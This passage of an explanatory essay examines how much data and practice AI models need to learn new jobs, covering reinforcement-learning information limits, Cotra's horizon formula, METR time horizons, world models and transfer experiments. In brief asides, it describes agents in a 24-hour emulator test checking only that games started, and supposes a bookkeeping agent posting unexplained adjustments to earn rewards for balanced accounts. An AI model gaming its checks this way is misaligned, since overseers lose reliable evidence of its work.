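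This argument is stronger than the comparison of mileages, though it assumes that such a system would have been affordable and small enough to put in a car. One opposing guess, held with about 60 percent confidence, is that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Standard Intelligence's model learned to steer around a block from under an hour of driving data. This shows that broad experience can reduce the data needed to start learning a new physical skill, but the task was too narrow to refute Byrnes.

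### The gap for one more task

Evolution and the senses help to explain only what a learner knows before it starts, so they don't explain why models would need as much additional data as Patel says they do. By the time a developer teaches a model accounting, the model has read more about accounting than any accountant. It may still lack experience of doing the work, which a trainee gets from watching colleagues.

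Patel's hundred professors for one programming language are only an illustration, however, and the measured gap between models and people depends on where the learning takes place. When a model can work out a new task within a session, it comes close to people in the game experiments, at least for tasks that last minutes or hours. The gap looks much larger when the model has to learn by changing its weights. Kim and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model further training in mathematics. A group of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, slightly outscored a single model trained with ordinary settings on 73 billion. Even so, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 work-years to read 4 billion tokens. If a student spends 2,000 hours on mathematics at school, each copy had about 100 times as much material, and the group still solved only 53 percent of a set of primary-school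 word problems.

That figure of 100 is rough, because the model was small, larger models learn more from each example, and Kim and colleagues were not trying to find the minimum amount of data needed. But it is a more useful guide to the cost of automating a job than a ratio of a million, which includes the data the model used to learn every other subject. If a trainee needs 20 practice reconciliations to learn a company's procedure, a model that needs a hundred times as many would need 2,000. At $1,000 each, they would cost $2 million, far more than the company would save by replacing one clerk.

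## How much a model learns from each attempt, and why long tasks cost more

A model needs many practice reconciliations partly because each attempt provides little information. When a trainee gets one wrong, a supervisor can point to the invoice that went into the wrong account. In the simplest form of RLVR, the model gets only a pass or a fail. That is at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

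A predictable result carries less than a bit. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in each result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 |

Very hard tasks are therefore inefficient to practise. At a 1 percent success rate, about 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Very easy tasks have the same problem, which makes high reliability harder to reach. If an accounting agent is already right 99 percent of the time, a developer who wants 99.9 percent has to run many successful attempts that teach it little.

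A pass or fail also doesn't show which step was responsible. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt succeeds despite a blunder, training makes the blunder more likely. Only averaging over many attempts separates good habits from bad ones. Suppose checking the opening balance raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 55 percent. To detect that difference at two standard errors, a researcher would need about 800 attempts with the check and 800 without it. If the check raised the rate to 70 percent, about 46 of each would be enough. Training is more efficient than this comparison suggests, because each attempt provides evidence about many habits at once.

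### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculated how much less information this is than a model gets in pretraining. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and late in pretraining, when the model can also use the context, the next token provides about 3 bits of new information. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

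In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit of information. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens, which would make it 3 million times less.

The totals differ just as widely. If a model made 64 attempts at each of the 11 million eight-hour tasks in Barnett and colleagues' 10,000 years of practice, the results would contain at most 700 million bits, or 88 megabytes. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's largest model contain about 12 terabytes, at 3 bits per token.

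But a few relevant bits can be more useful than many irrelevant ones. Ord gives the example of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, whose exact wording is hard to predict and of little use, whereas the result of a task is nearly always relevant to doing that task. Pretraining may also have already taught the model most of the skill. If a model can produce 1,000 different procedures for reconciling an account, and one of them is reliable, identifying that one takes only 10 bits.

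Practice is a much worse way than reading to learn new facts. By Ord's measure, a 500-word page of new tax rules contains about 2,000 bits, so a model would need at least 2,000 attempts graded pass or fail to get as much information from practice. Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training.

Ord accepts that these points could greatly weaken his argument. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits how broadly models learn more than how deeply. Reinforcement learning has produced impressive results in mathematics and coding, where developers concentrated the training, but he expects it to produce fewer unplanned abilities than scaling up pretraining did.

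### Cotra's horizon formula

A task that takes a month still gives only one bit if the developer grades it as a pass or a fail. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this problem central to a forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes Cotra's report as the first discussion of AI horizons that its authors know of. Cotra estimated the computing power needed for training as

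computing power = F × H × K × P^α.

P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra set α at about 0.8, so a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as many examples. F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. H is the effective horizon, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

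Cotra explained the horizon in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan by asking what counts as one example. A language model predicts a word and gets the answer immediately. A program playing StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and a student may work on a math problem for an hour before looking up the answer.

Noisy feedback is a different problem from delayed feedback. If a developer withheld half the answers from an image classifier, the classifier would need twice as many images but could process them in parallel. An agent that makes coffee gets a perfectly clear result, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, boiled the water and poured the cup. Cotra treated the two problems differently because she expected horizons to grow as developers moved to more realistic tasks. Judging by their settings, Atari agents in 2015 optimized for rewards over the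 next 7 seconds, while the StarCraft and Dota agents of 2020 optimized for rewards over the next 5 to 10 minutes.

The formula makes the cost of training proportional to H. In Cotra's central case, a model with 300 trillion parameters needs about 10 trillion examples. At one subjective second each, they amount to about 47 trillion tokens of text, which is not far above the largest published training runs of 2026. At an hour each, they amount to 1.1 billion years of experience. Cotra had no way to measure the right value, so she put 65 percent of her weight on three cases, for which Epoch AI gives these central estimates:

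| Case | Effective horizon | Computing power, with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP |

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved towards the short-horizon case. She had taken long horizons seriously mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. Training that ability directly might require a great many examples of learning a skill from scratch, each lasting as long as a person takes to learn one. By 2022 she thought the first transformative models could do without this ability, because inefficient learners might speed up AI research first, as in the plan that Forethought later defended.

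Cotra had not seen much evidence that developers could train efficient learning cheaply. She wrote that a model would provide such evidence if it trained on various video games and could then learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. The reasoning models in *Reason to Play* have since come close to this in small games, and they were trained mostly by predicting text.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, rules out a horizon of seconds because models can already do most tasks of that length without being AGI. It calls a horizon of years unlikely because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. Both arguments concern the length of tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's H describes the feedback a model needs during training. Judged by training feedback, the short-horizon case has held up better. Developers train models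 mostly on next-token prediction, with some practice on longer tasks, and the resulting agents can do software work that takes a person a day or more.

The retrospective also found that the choice of horizon was not the forecast's main error. Cotra had expected effective computing power, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. The long case needs 100,000 times as much computing power as the short one. Growth at Cotra's rate would take nine years to cover that difference, while growth at the actual rate would take less than five.

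### Whether practice on short tasks carries over to long ones

If agents could do long tasks only after practising equally long ones, progress would slow as tasks grew longer. Most training is on short tasks. As a rough illustration, AI Futures Project suggests that perhaps 90 percent of training is next-token prediction, 9 percent is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1 percent is everything else.

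Agents have nevertheless improved quickly at long tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few long tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

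Cotra's explanation is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Splitting up the work of fixing a single bug doesn't help, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a month of work on an online shop divides fairly naturally into parts such as the checkout page and the stock system. If nearly all long projects were like this, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

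The month-end close divides in a similar way, into reconciliations, accruals and reports. But an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Ord has shown that METR's results fit reasonably well with a simple rule in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then complete a task of t hours with probability

0.5^(t/12).

By this rule, it would be 90 percent reliable only on tasks of up to 1.8 hours, and 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. It would complete a task requiring a month of work (167 hours) about once in 15,000 attempts.

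Practising on long tasks therefore provides less information per hour, because each attempt takes longer and almost always fails. Under the same rule, a month-long attempt provides a thousandth of a bit, and practising on such tasks yields about 14,000 times less information per hour of work than practising on 12-hour ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because agents' failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. A developer can also lengthen tasks gradually, since the same agent would complete a 24-hour task a quarter of the time and each result would still provide 0.81 bits.

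Gradually lengthening the training tasks makes the growth in time horizons hard to interpret. Agents may be carrying skills over from short tasks, or developers may be giving them longer ones to practise on. Developers have also used far more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Time horizons and computing power have risen together at OpenAI, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice on longer tasks.

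METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes long jobs difficult. METR (2026) cautions that all of them are self-contained and none involves a continuing exchange with a person, whereas most human work lasting months requires collaboration. An agent that can close a fictional company's books may do worse when it has to chase a colleague for a missing receipt.

Even on self-contained work, early good results may not last. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* describes a test in which agents had 24 hours to write software that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. They could compare their version with a perfect reference at any point, yet most only checked that the games started. More sophisticated models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes got past the start menu, but none played the games. The agents' software usually started up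 well and then went wrong during play.

Agents may also be reliable only on tasks much shorter than the headline figures suggest. Redwood Research forecast that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days. Under Ord's rule, a 50 percent horizon of one work-year would imply a 90 percent horizon of nearly two months. The gap in Redwood's forecast is much larger, as one would expect if some tasks, even short ones, contain a step that the agent can hardly ever do.

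### Getting more from each real attempt

A developer can get more information from each attempt by grading the intermediate steps. Suppose a month-end close includes 20 reconciliations and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 20 right only 12 percent of the time, so a single grade for the whole close provides about 0.5 bits of information. Grading each reconciliation provides 9.4 bits and shows where the mistakes are. Cotra made the same point about long-horizon tasks, which become easier to learn if the developer rewards progress along the way.

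But the intermediate grades have to measure the right thing. An agent rewarded for every balanced account might learn to post unexplained adjustments until the accounts balance. Finer scoring also has diminishing returns. A score stored as a 32-bit number could carry up to 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Developers can also store attempts and train on them again, a method called replay. Old attempts become less useful as the model improves, because they show the results of choices it might no longer make. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, therefore re-examines stored attempts with its current model to better estimate what it should have done.

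EfficientZero V2 also practises inside a learned simulation, or world model. A pass or fail result leaves out most of what happens in an attempt. A bookkeeping agent sees error messages and changing balances, but RLVR does not usually train the model to predict them. A world model learns to predict such things, so the agent can try actions in the simulation before taking them for real. At each step, EfficientZero V2 samples several possible actions, simulates what would follow from each, and concentrates its remaining simulations on the most promising.

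After 100,000 steps of each Atari game, or about two hours of play, EfficientZero V2 scored above the human baseline in 15 of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its median score was 1.29. Its mean was higher, at 2.43, because it did extremely well in some games. It did badly in some games that require a lot of exploration before the first reward.

Cotra had already objected to treating the original EfficientZero as evidence of human-like efficiency. EfficientZero needed a couple of hours to learn that the paddle moves left and right, or that touching an enemy is fatal. She estimated that a person would work these things out in 15 to 60 seconds, which is at least 120 times faster. Part of that difference comes from prior knowledge, as in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

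Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied the idea to Minecraft, a much more complicated game. The researchers used 2,500 hours of recordings, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, to train a model to predict how the game would respond to each action. The agent then practised entirely inside that model. When it played the real game, it was able to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in sequence. No earlier agent had done this using recordings alone. Dreamer 4 also did much better than older agents that had learned to imitate players from 100 times as much data.

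Dreamer 4's world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of its 2,500 hours of Minecraft recordings included mouse and keyboard data. That is about 15 months of one person's full-time work, with mouse and keyboard data for two and a half weeks of it. If office software were as predictable as Minecraft, a single department could supply that much.

Byrnes's objection to counting repeated passes through a text applies to simulated practice too. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how the system learns. By that standard, EfficientZero V2 learned from far more than two hours of play.

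World models are less useful for much of coding and bookkeeping, where running the actual software is more accurate than predicting its responses and often costs less. They would be most useful where each real attempt is slow or expensive, but they have to learn from those same scarce attempts. Nobody has yet demonstrated a world model broad enough for an agent to practise office work in general.

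### Why developers want many different tasks

More attempts at one task are a poor substitute for new tasks. In the discussion published by Mechanize, Erdil says that developers usually use each task only a couple of times in a training run, with a group of attempts each time. He says that because models learn inefficiently, too little variety leads to poor generalisation. An agent that repeatedly reconciles the same company's March accounts may learn that the company paid one invoice twice, which won't help it reconcile the April accounts.

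A simple calculation shows why variety helps. Suppose that a developer measures how much a new habit helps on n tasks, with k attempts at each. If B is the variance between tasks and W the variance between attempts at the same task, the variance of the average is

(B + W/k) / n.

Extra attempts per task reduce only the second term. If B and W are equal, 400 tasks with 16 attempts each give about a quarter of the variance of 100 tasks with 64 attempts each, although both use 6,400 attempts.

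New tasks cost more than new attempts, so the cheapest option is somewhere in between. If a task costs C dollars and an attempt costs c, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

k = √(WC / Bc).

If a task costs $1,000 and an attempt costs $7.50, as Erdil and colleagues' token prices imply, that works out to about 12 attempts per task when B and W are equal. If a task costs $200, it is about 5. Hard tasks need more attempts so that at least one succeeds. The calculation also suggests why a developer might discard a task once the model solves it 70 percent of the time. Each result still provides 0.88 bits, but a growing share of that information is specific to that one task.

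Variety is hardest to provide for long tasks. The 10,000 years of practice that Barnett and colleagues proposed could include 88 million different one-hour tasks, but only about 525,000 month-long ones. If a developer chose the month-long tasks, what the model learned from each would have to help it much more with the others.

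## How much carries over from trained tasks to new ones

Transfer is improvement on one task from training on others. If practice on reconciliations also makes an agent better at payroll, its developer can buy less payroll data. Patel disagrees with Barnett and colleagues mainly about how large this saving is. Experiments on transfer provide the most direct evidence.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

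One way to measure transfer is by the amount of data it saves. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained small language models at OpenAI to predict Python code. Some models saw only Python, while others first read English text. Suppose a model that has read English reaches a certain loss after 1 million characters of Python, and a model of the same size that has read only Python needs 50 million characters to do as well. The English was then worth 49 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this the effective data transferred, and they found that when Python was scarce it followed a simple law:

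D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to experiments. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python therefore has

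D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

According to this formula, training on English helped the model as much as about 475 times the Python data it received would have. The measured figure for the same case is closer to 1,000, so the formula is off by about a factor of two here.

Because α is small, ten times as much Python raises the transferred data by only about half, and the multiplier falls from 475 to 72. Pretraining therefore helps most when a developer has very little data and needs only modest skill. With the same amount of Python, making the model ten times larger raises the transferred data 2.4-fold, about as much as using 100 times as much Python would.

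Hernandez and colleagues also replaced half of the English with code in other programming languages, which is a closer test of whether learning one office job helps with another. For a model the size of GPT-3, they estimated that this would raise the value of pretraining, before any fine-tuning on Python, from the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python to 4.1 billion. They had expected more than this elevenfold gain, and concluded that training on Python improves a model's Python much more than training on other languages does.

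The law is now mainly of historical interest. The largest models tested were about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and the experiments measured how well models predicted text, without reinforcement learning. They tested transfer only to Python. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining made the smallest models perform worse than models trained from scratch.

A later study added a term that bears directly on the dispute. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and fitted its loss on a new kind of text as

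L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E.

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. A, α and β are again fitted constants, with different values from those in the 2021 law. G is the transfer gap, which remains even when more pretraining shrinks the term with p towards zero. Only data from the new task can reduce the loss that G causes. If G is close to zero for most office work, Barnett and colleagues are right to expect new skills to need little data, but if it is large, a developer has to keep buying data for each job, however much it spends on pretraining. The paper says a different formula might fit better, and it did not study agents.

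### Agents trained on a few examples

Some researchers have trained agents on a few hundred demonstrations or fewer and reported large gains. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people spent a day recording themselves doing 312 short tasks on Windows computers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote out the reasoning that might have led to each action and proposed nine alternative actions for each step. The researchers used the resulting 27,000 training samples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose success rate on 141 Windows tasks rose from 14.9 to 36.0 percent. Claude scored 32.6 percent on the same tasks.

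He and colleagues also trained versions on parts of this data:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings, with reasoning written by Claude | 17.2% |
| 3,120 complete attempts by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings, plus nine alternative actions per step from Claude | 36.0% |

Training on the human recordings alone produced only 2.3 of the 21.1 points gained. Claude supplied nine-tenths of the actions in the full training set and all of the written reasoning. The recordings still helped, because Claude generated one step at a time from a point that a person had reached correctly. When Claude attempted whole tasks itself, an early mistake could spoil the later steps.

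Some of the improvement carried over to Linux, although all the training was on Windows. On 339 Linux tasks that were possible to complete, the success rate rose from 4.4 to 10.9 percent. The agent did worse when it was allowed more steps than it had trained for. Over 90 percent of the recordings had at most 15 steps, and when He and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, the success rate fell from 36.0 to 31.4 percent. The agent often failed to notice that it had finished and then undid its own work.

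The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number in *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used only 78, all of software development or research. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5, repeating each one until they succeeded. Fine-tuning Z.ai's GLM-4.5 on these demonstrations raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 demonstrations from another collection raised the score only to 47.8 percent, and two other collections, of 260 and 7,610 demonstrations, lowered it.

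Part of the gain probably came from familiarity with the test. Xiao and colleagues recorded the demonstrations in the same command-line program that the agents used for AgencyBench. The sample request in their paper, for a web version of the board game Gomoku with a computer opponent, also closely matches one of the ten test tasks. The gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. Across seven scores for coding, science and customer service, the average rose from 42.1 to 45.6 percent with the program, and from 48.7 to about 50 percent without it. The original model scored lower on these tests with the program than without it, and it seems to have learned from the demonstrations to use the program better.

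### Whether training teaches a skill or brings it out

Seventy-eight demonstrations are probably too few to teach a model to write software and do research from nothing. Such training may instead draw on skills the model already has. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that practice on even a single example could improve reasoning as much as practice on thousands. One example can't contain the methods needed for all the others, and the paper concludes that training brought out an ability the base model already had.

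The computer-use results fit this explanation. He and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training and found that the agent had become better at planning, such as checking its work and recovering from mistakes. They saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of software or the accuracy of its clicks. When they trained a model with a tenth as many parameters on the same 27,000 samples, its success rate rose only from 5.0 to 6.4 percent, because it lacked the knowledge and accuracy to carry out better plans. Training also could not bring out a skill that neither the large model nor its teacher, Claude, had. On 42 tasks in the office suite LibreOffice, the large model went from no successes to two, and Claude managed only one.

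A developer could test this more directly by giving the untrained model 100 attempts at each task. If it succeeds at least once on nearly every task the trained model can do, training has mostly made an existing ability reliable. If it never succeeds on many of them, training has probably added new abilities.

Automating a job costs less when earlier training has already covered the skills it needs, because bringing them out takes little data. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of environments for reinforcement learning, finds strong transfer between mathematics, coding and science, which it attributes to their large share of pretraining data. Training on abstract logic puzzles, which are rarer in that data, helps little in other domains. Pretraining data covers tax law and double-entry bookkeeping extensively, so a few demonstrations might be enough to get a model to apply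 them, but would not be enough to teach it how one company treats its unusual contracts.

The size of a small demonstration set also leaves out the data used to train the models involved. Teaching a skill looks inexpensive in these studies partly because another company had already paid for that earlier training. The 78 demonstrations contain about 3.3 million tokens, but GLM-4.5, which learned from them, had already trained on about 23 trillion, or 7 million times as many. GPT-5, which helped to produce the demonstrations, had its own training data, including whatever OpenAI had paid experts to write. Claude, which suggested about 24,000 actions, had also been trained on earlier data.

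A developer behind the leaders can buy answers from a stronger model and train on them. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, so it must get the first good demonstrations of a skill from people or from its model's own practice. It has to do this only once, because its next model can learn from the last one's attempts. The industry as a whole may therefore need expert data once for each skill rather than for each new model.

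### Training in one environment and testing in others

A stricter test of transfer gives the agent no examples of the target task at all. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and then tested them in four others. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), questions to answer with a search engine (SearchQA), a text game about crafting items (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). The training sets contained between 444 and 4,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each. These are the scores, in percent, for the model with 7 billion parameters:

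| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments, 15 rose and five fell. The biggest gain came between two similar tasks. Practice with a search engine taught the model to search a shop using the important details of a request instead of pasting in the whole request, as the original model had. The biggest loss came from training in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. The model came to depend on the list and did badly in the shop, which doesn't provide one.

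Skills carried over much better within an environment than between environments. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5 percent. An agent that has learned to reconcile one company's accounts in a bookkeeping package may therefore do well with another company's accounts in the same package, but much worse in a package that works differently.

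Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment and then in a second, which comes closer to testing the escape-velocity hypothesis. The models mostly kept their first skill. But in just five of 20 pairings, a model with earlier training beat one trained only in the second environment, and on average it scored 2.3 points lower. These results give no sign that each new skill was easier to learn than the last, though one earlier environment isn't broad experience, and final scores don't measure how many examples a model needed.

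In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent on one task lowered its scores on other tasks more often than it raised them. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in four environments: WebShop (shopping), ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so in their main comparison they first fine-tuned it on recorded attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Reinforcement learning in any one environment then lowered its scores in all three others. Without the recorded attempts, some losses were much larger. For example, training in WebShop cut the success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8 to 10.8 percent.

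Training on the recorded attempts helped a model keep the skills they covered when it later practiced a different task, but left it more likely to lose other skills. Practice on Sokoban reduced the shopping score by 56 percent in a model that had not seen the recordings, but by only 11 percent in one that had. After practice on the shopping task, the score on Sokoban, which the recordings did not include, fell by 36 percent in the model that had seen them and rose slightly in the other. A developer can limit such losses by mixing old tasks into new training, which takes computing power but little new data.

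Liu and colleagues also found that agents kept more of their other abilities after training in environments with long descriptions and long plans. Realism mattered less, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle damaged other abilities less than training on realistic household chores. They then added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the attempts. Combined scores in the other environments rose in all six comparisons, by a relative 6 to 43 percent. Because they used only four environments, they call their evidence about what makes an environment useful indicative rather than conclusive.

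In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) come to a different conclusion about realism. They work at Surge, the data supplier that built the environment they tested. The environment, CoreCraft, simulates customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each, and a language model graded the answers. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

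The model's success rate on 150 new CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. It also improved on four scores from outside tests:

| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls to software functions | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for a different retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon: 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

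Toolathlon is the most informative of these because many of its tasks, such as grading coursework or managing servers, have little to do with customer support. Training made the model more reliable as well as more capable, raising the share of Toolathlon tasks it completed in all three runs from 9.3 to 17.6 percent. The model also took more steps per task after training, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking.

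The average changes differ greatly between the three studies, although percentage points on different tests are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Parameters | Average change where trained | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 7 billion | +41.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues, after fine-tuning on recordings | 8 billion | +36.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Mehta and colleagues | 357 billion | +11.4 points | +5.2 points |

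Model size probably explains part of the difference. A large model that can already use many tools can apply a better way of working to all of them, whereas a small one may learn habits that suit only its training environment. The choice of outside tests also matters. Mehta and colleagues tested only function calls, customer service and office-style tool use, all of which share the form of the training tasks. They report no losses, but these tests would not have detected a loss in mathematics or writing. They also did not train the same model in a simplified version of CoreCraft, so their results cannot show that realism caused the transfer.

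Their result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Practice in one fictional company improved work in dozens of unrelated applications, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the model still failed nearly two-thirds of new tasks in the environment it had trained in, although missing a single criterion counts as failure. It also stayed weak in some Toolathlon categories, completing only 13 percent of monitoring tasks and 8 percent of tasks in the note-taking application Notion. Mehta and colleagues suggest that some abilities may need environments of their own, which is close to Patel's view. At typical prices, the 1,000 training tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

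Training unrelated to the target software can also transfer. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* reports that extra training on mathematics and coding alone improved an agent's work on websites. In one example, the agent had to find a shop's product reviews. The original model kept scrolling and gave up, while the trained one worked out that the reviews were probably under the marketing menu. The text does not give the size of the gains. The article also warns that agents overfit easily, and that specialised training can weaken general reasoning unless developers keep including reasoning data.

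### Robots

Physical tasks are a useful test because text contains little direct experience of them. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a trial in which eight employees, none robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Before the trial, in August 2025, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it failed.

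Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with a newer model (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). Clark, in *Import AI 466*, says that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The people working with Claude the year before had needed 181 minutes for the whole set. The newer model failed to move a ball back to its starting position after hitting it, which people had also found difficult. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, attributes the improvement to general scaling and not to any concerted effort to train for robotics.

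If so, this is one of the clearest cases of transfer to a new field, but most of what transferred was probably programming. An off-the-shelf robot dog comes with software for walking and balancing. The model had to work out how to connect to the robot, read its sensors and send it commands, much as a coding agent would with an unfamiliar program. Getting better at coding could therefore make the model much better at controlling this robot, even if it learned very little about movement.

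Clark describes ACT-2, a model that the company Sunday made for its household robot. The robot folded nine types of garment with a success rate of 99.1 percent, or about seven failures in 785 attempts, though it found blouses harder than T-shirts. Sunday pretrains a large model, then improves it with a small amount of data from its own robots. The stronger the pretrained model, the better these improvements carried over to homes the robot had not seen. Sunday also says the model can learn a new behaviour from a single demonstration.

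The result fits the 2021 transfer law, in which pretraining multiplies the value of each later example. But Sunday still had to pretrain at large scale first. The mileage of self-driving cars shows how much physical experience a developer may have to collect before a system is reliable. No general language model has yet made such physical data unnecessary for controlling a car or a robot hand.

An agent can do many office tasks using coding skills it already has. For example, if a bookkeeping package accepts commands from other programs, the agent can operate it by writing code and may need little practice with that package. But if the software works only through the screen, the agent has to learn where the controls are and how they respond.

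### Why outsiders cannot measure transfer

Suppose a new commercial model is 20 points better at bookkeeping than the last one. The improvement fits Patel's view if the developer bought thousands of bookkeeping tasks, but it is strong evidence for Barnett and colleagues if the developer bought none. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the leading companies do not publish lists of their training tasks.

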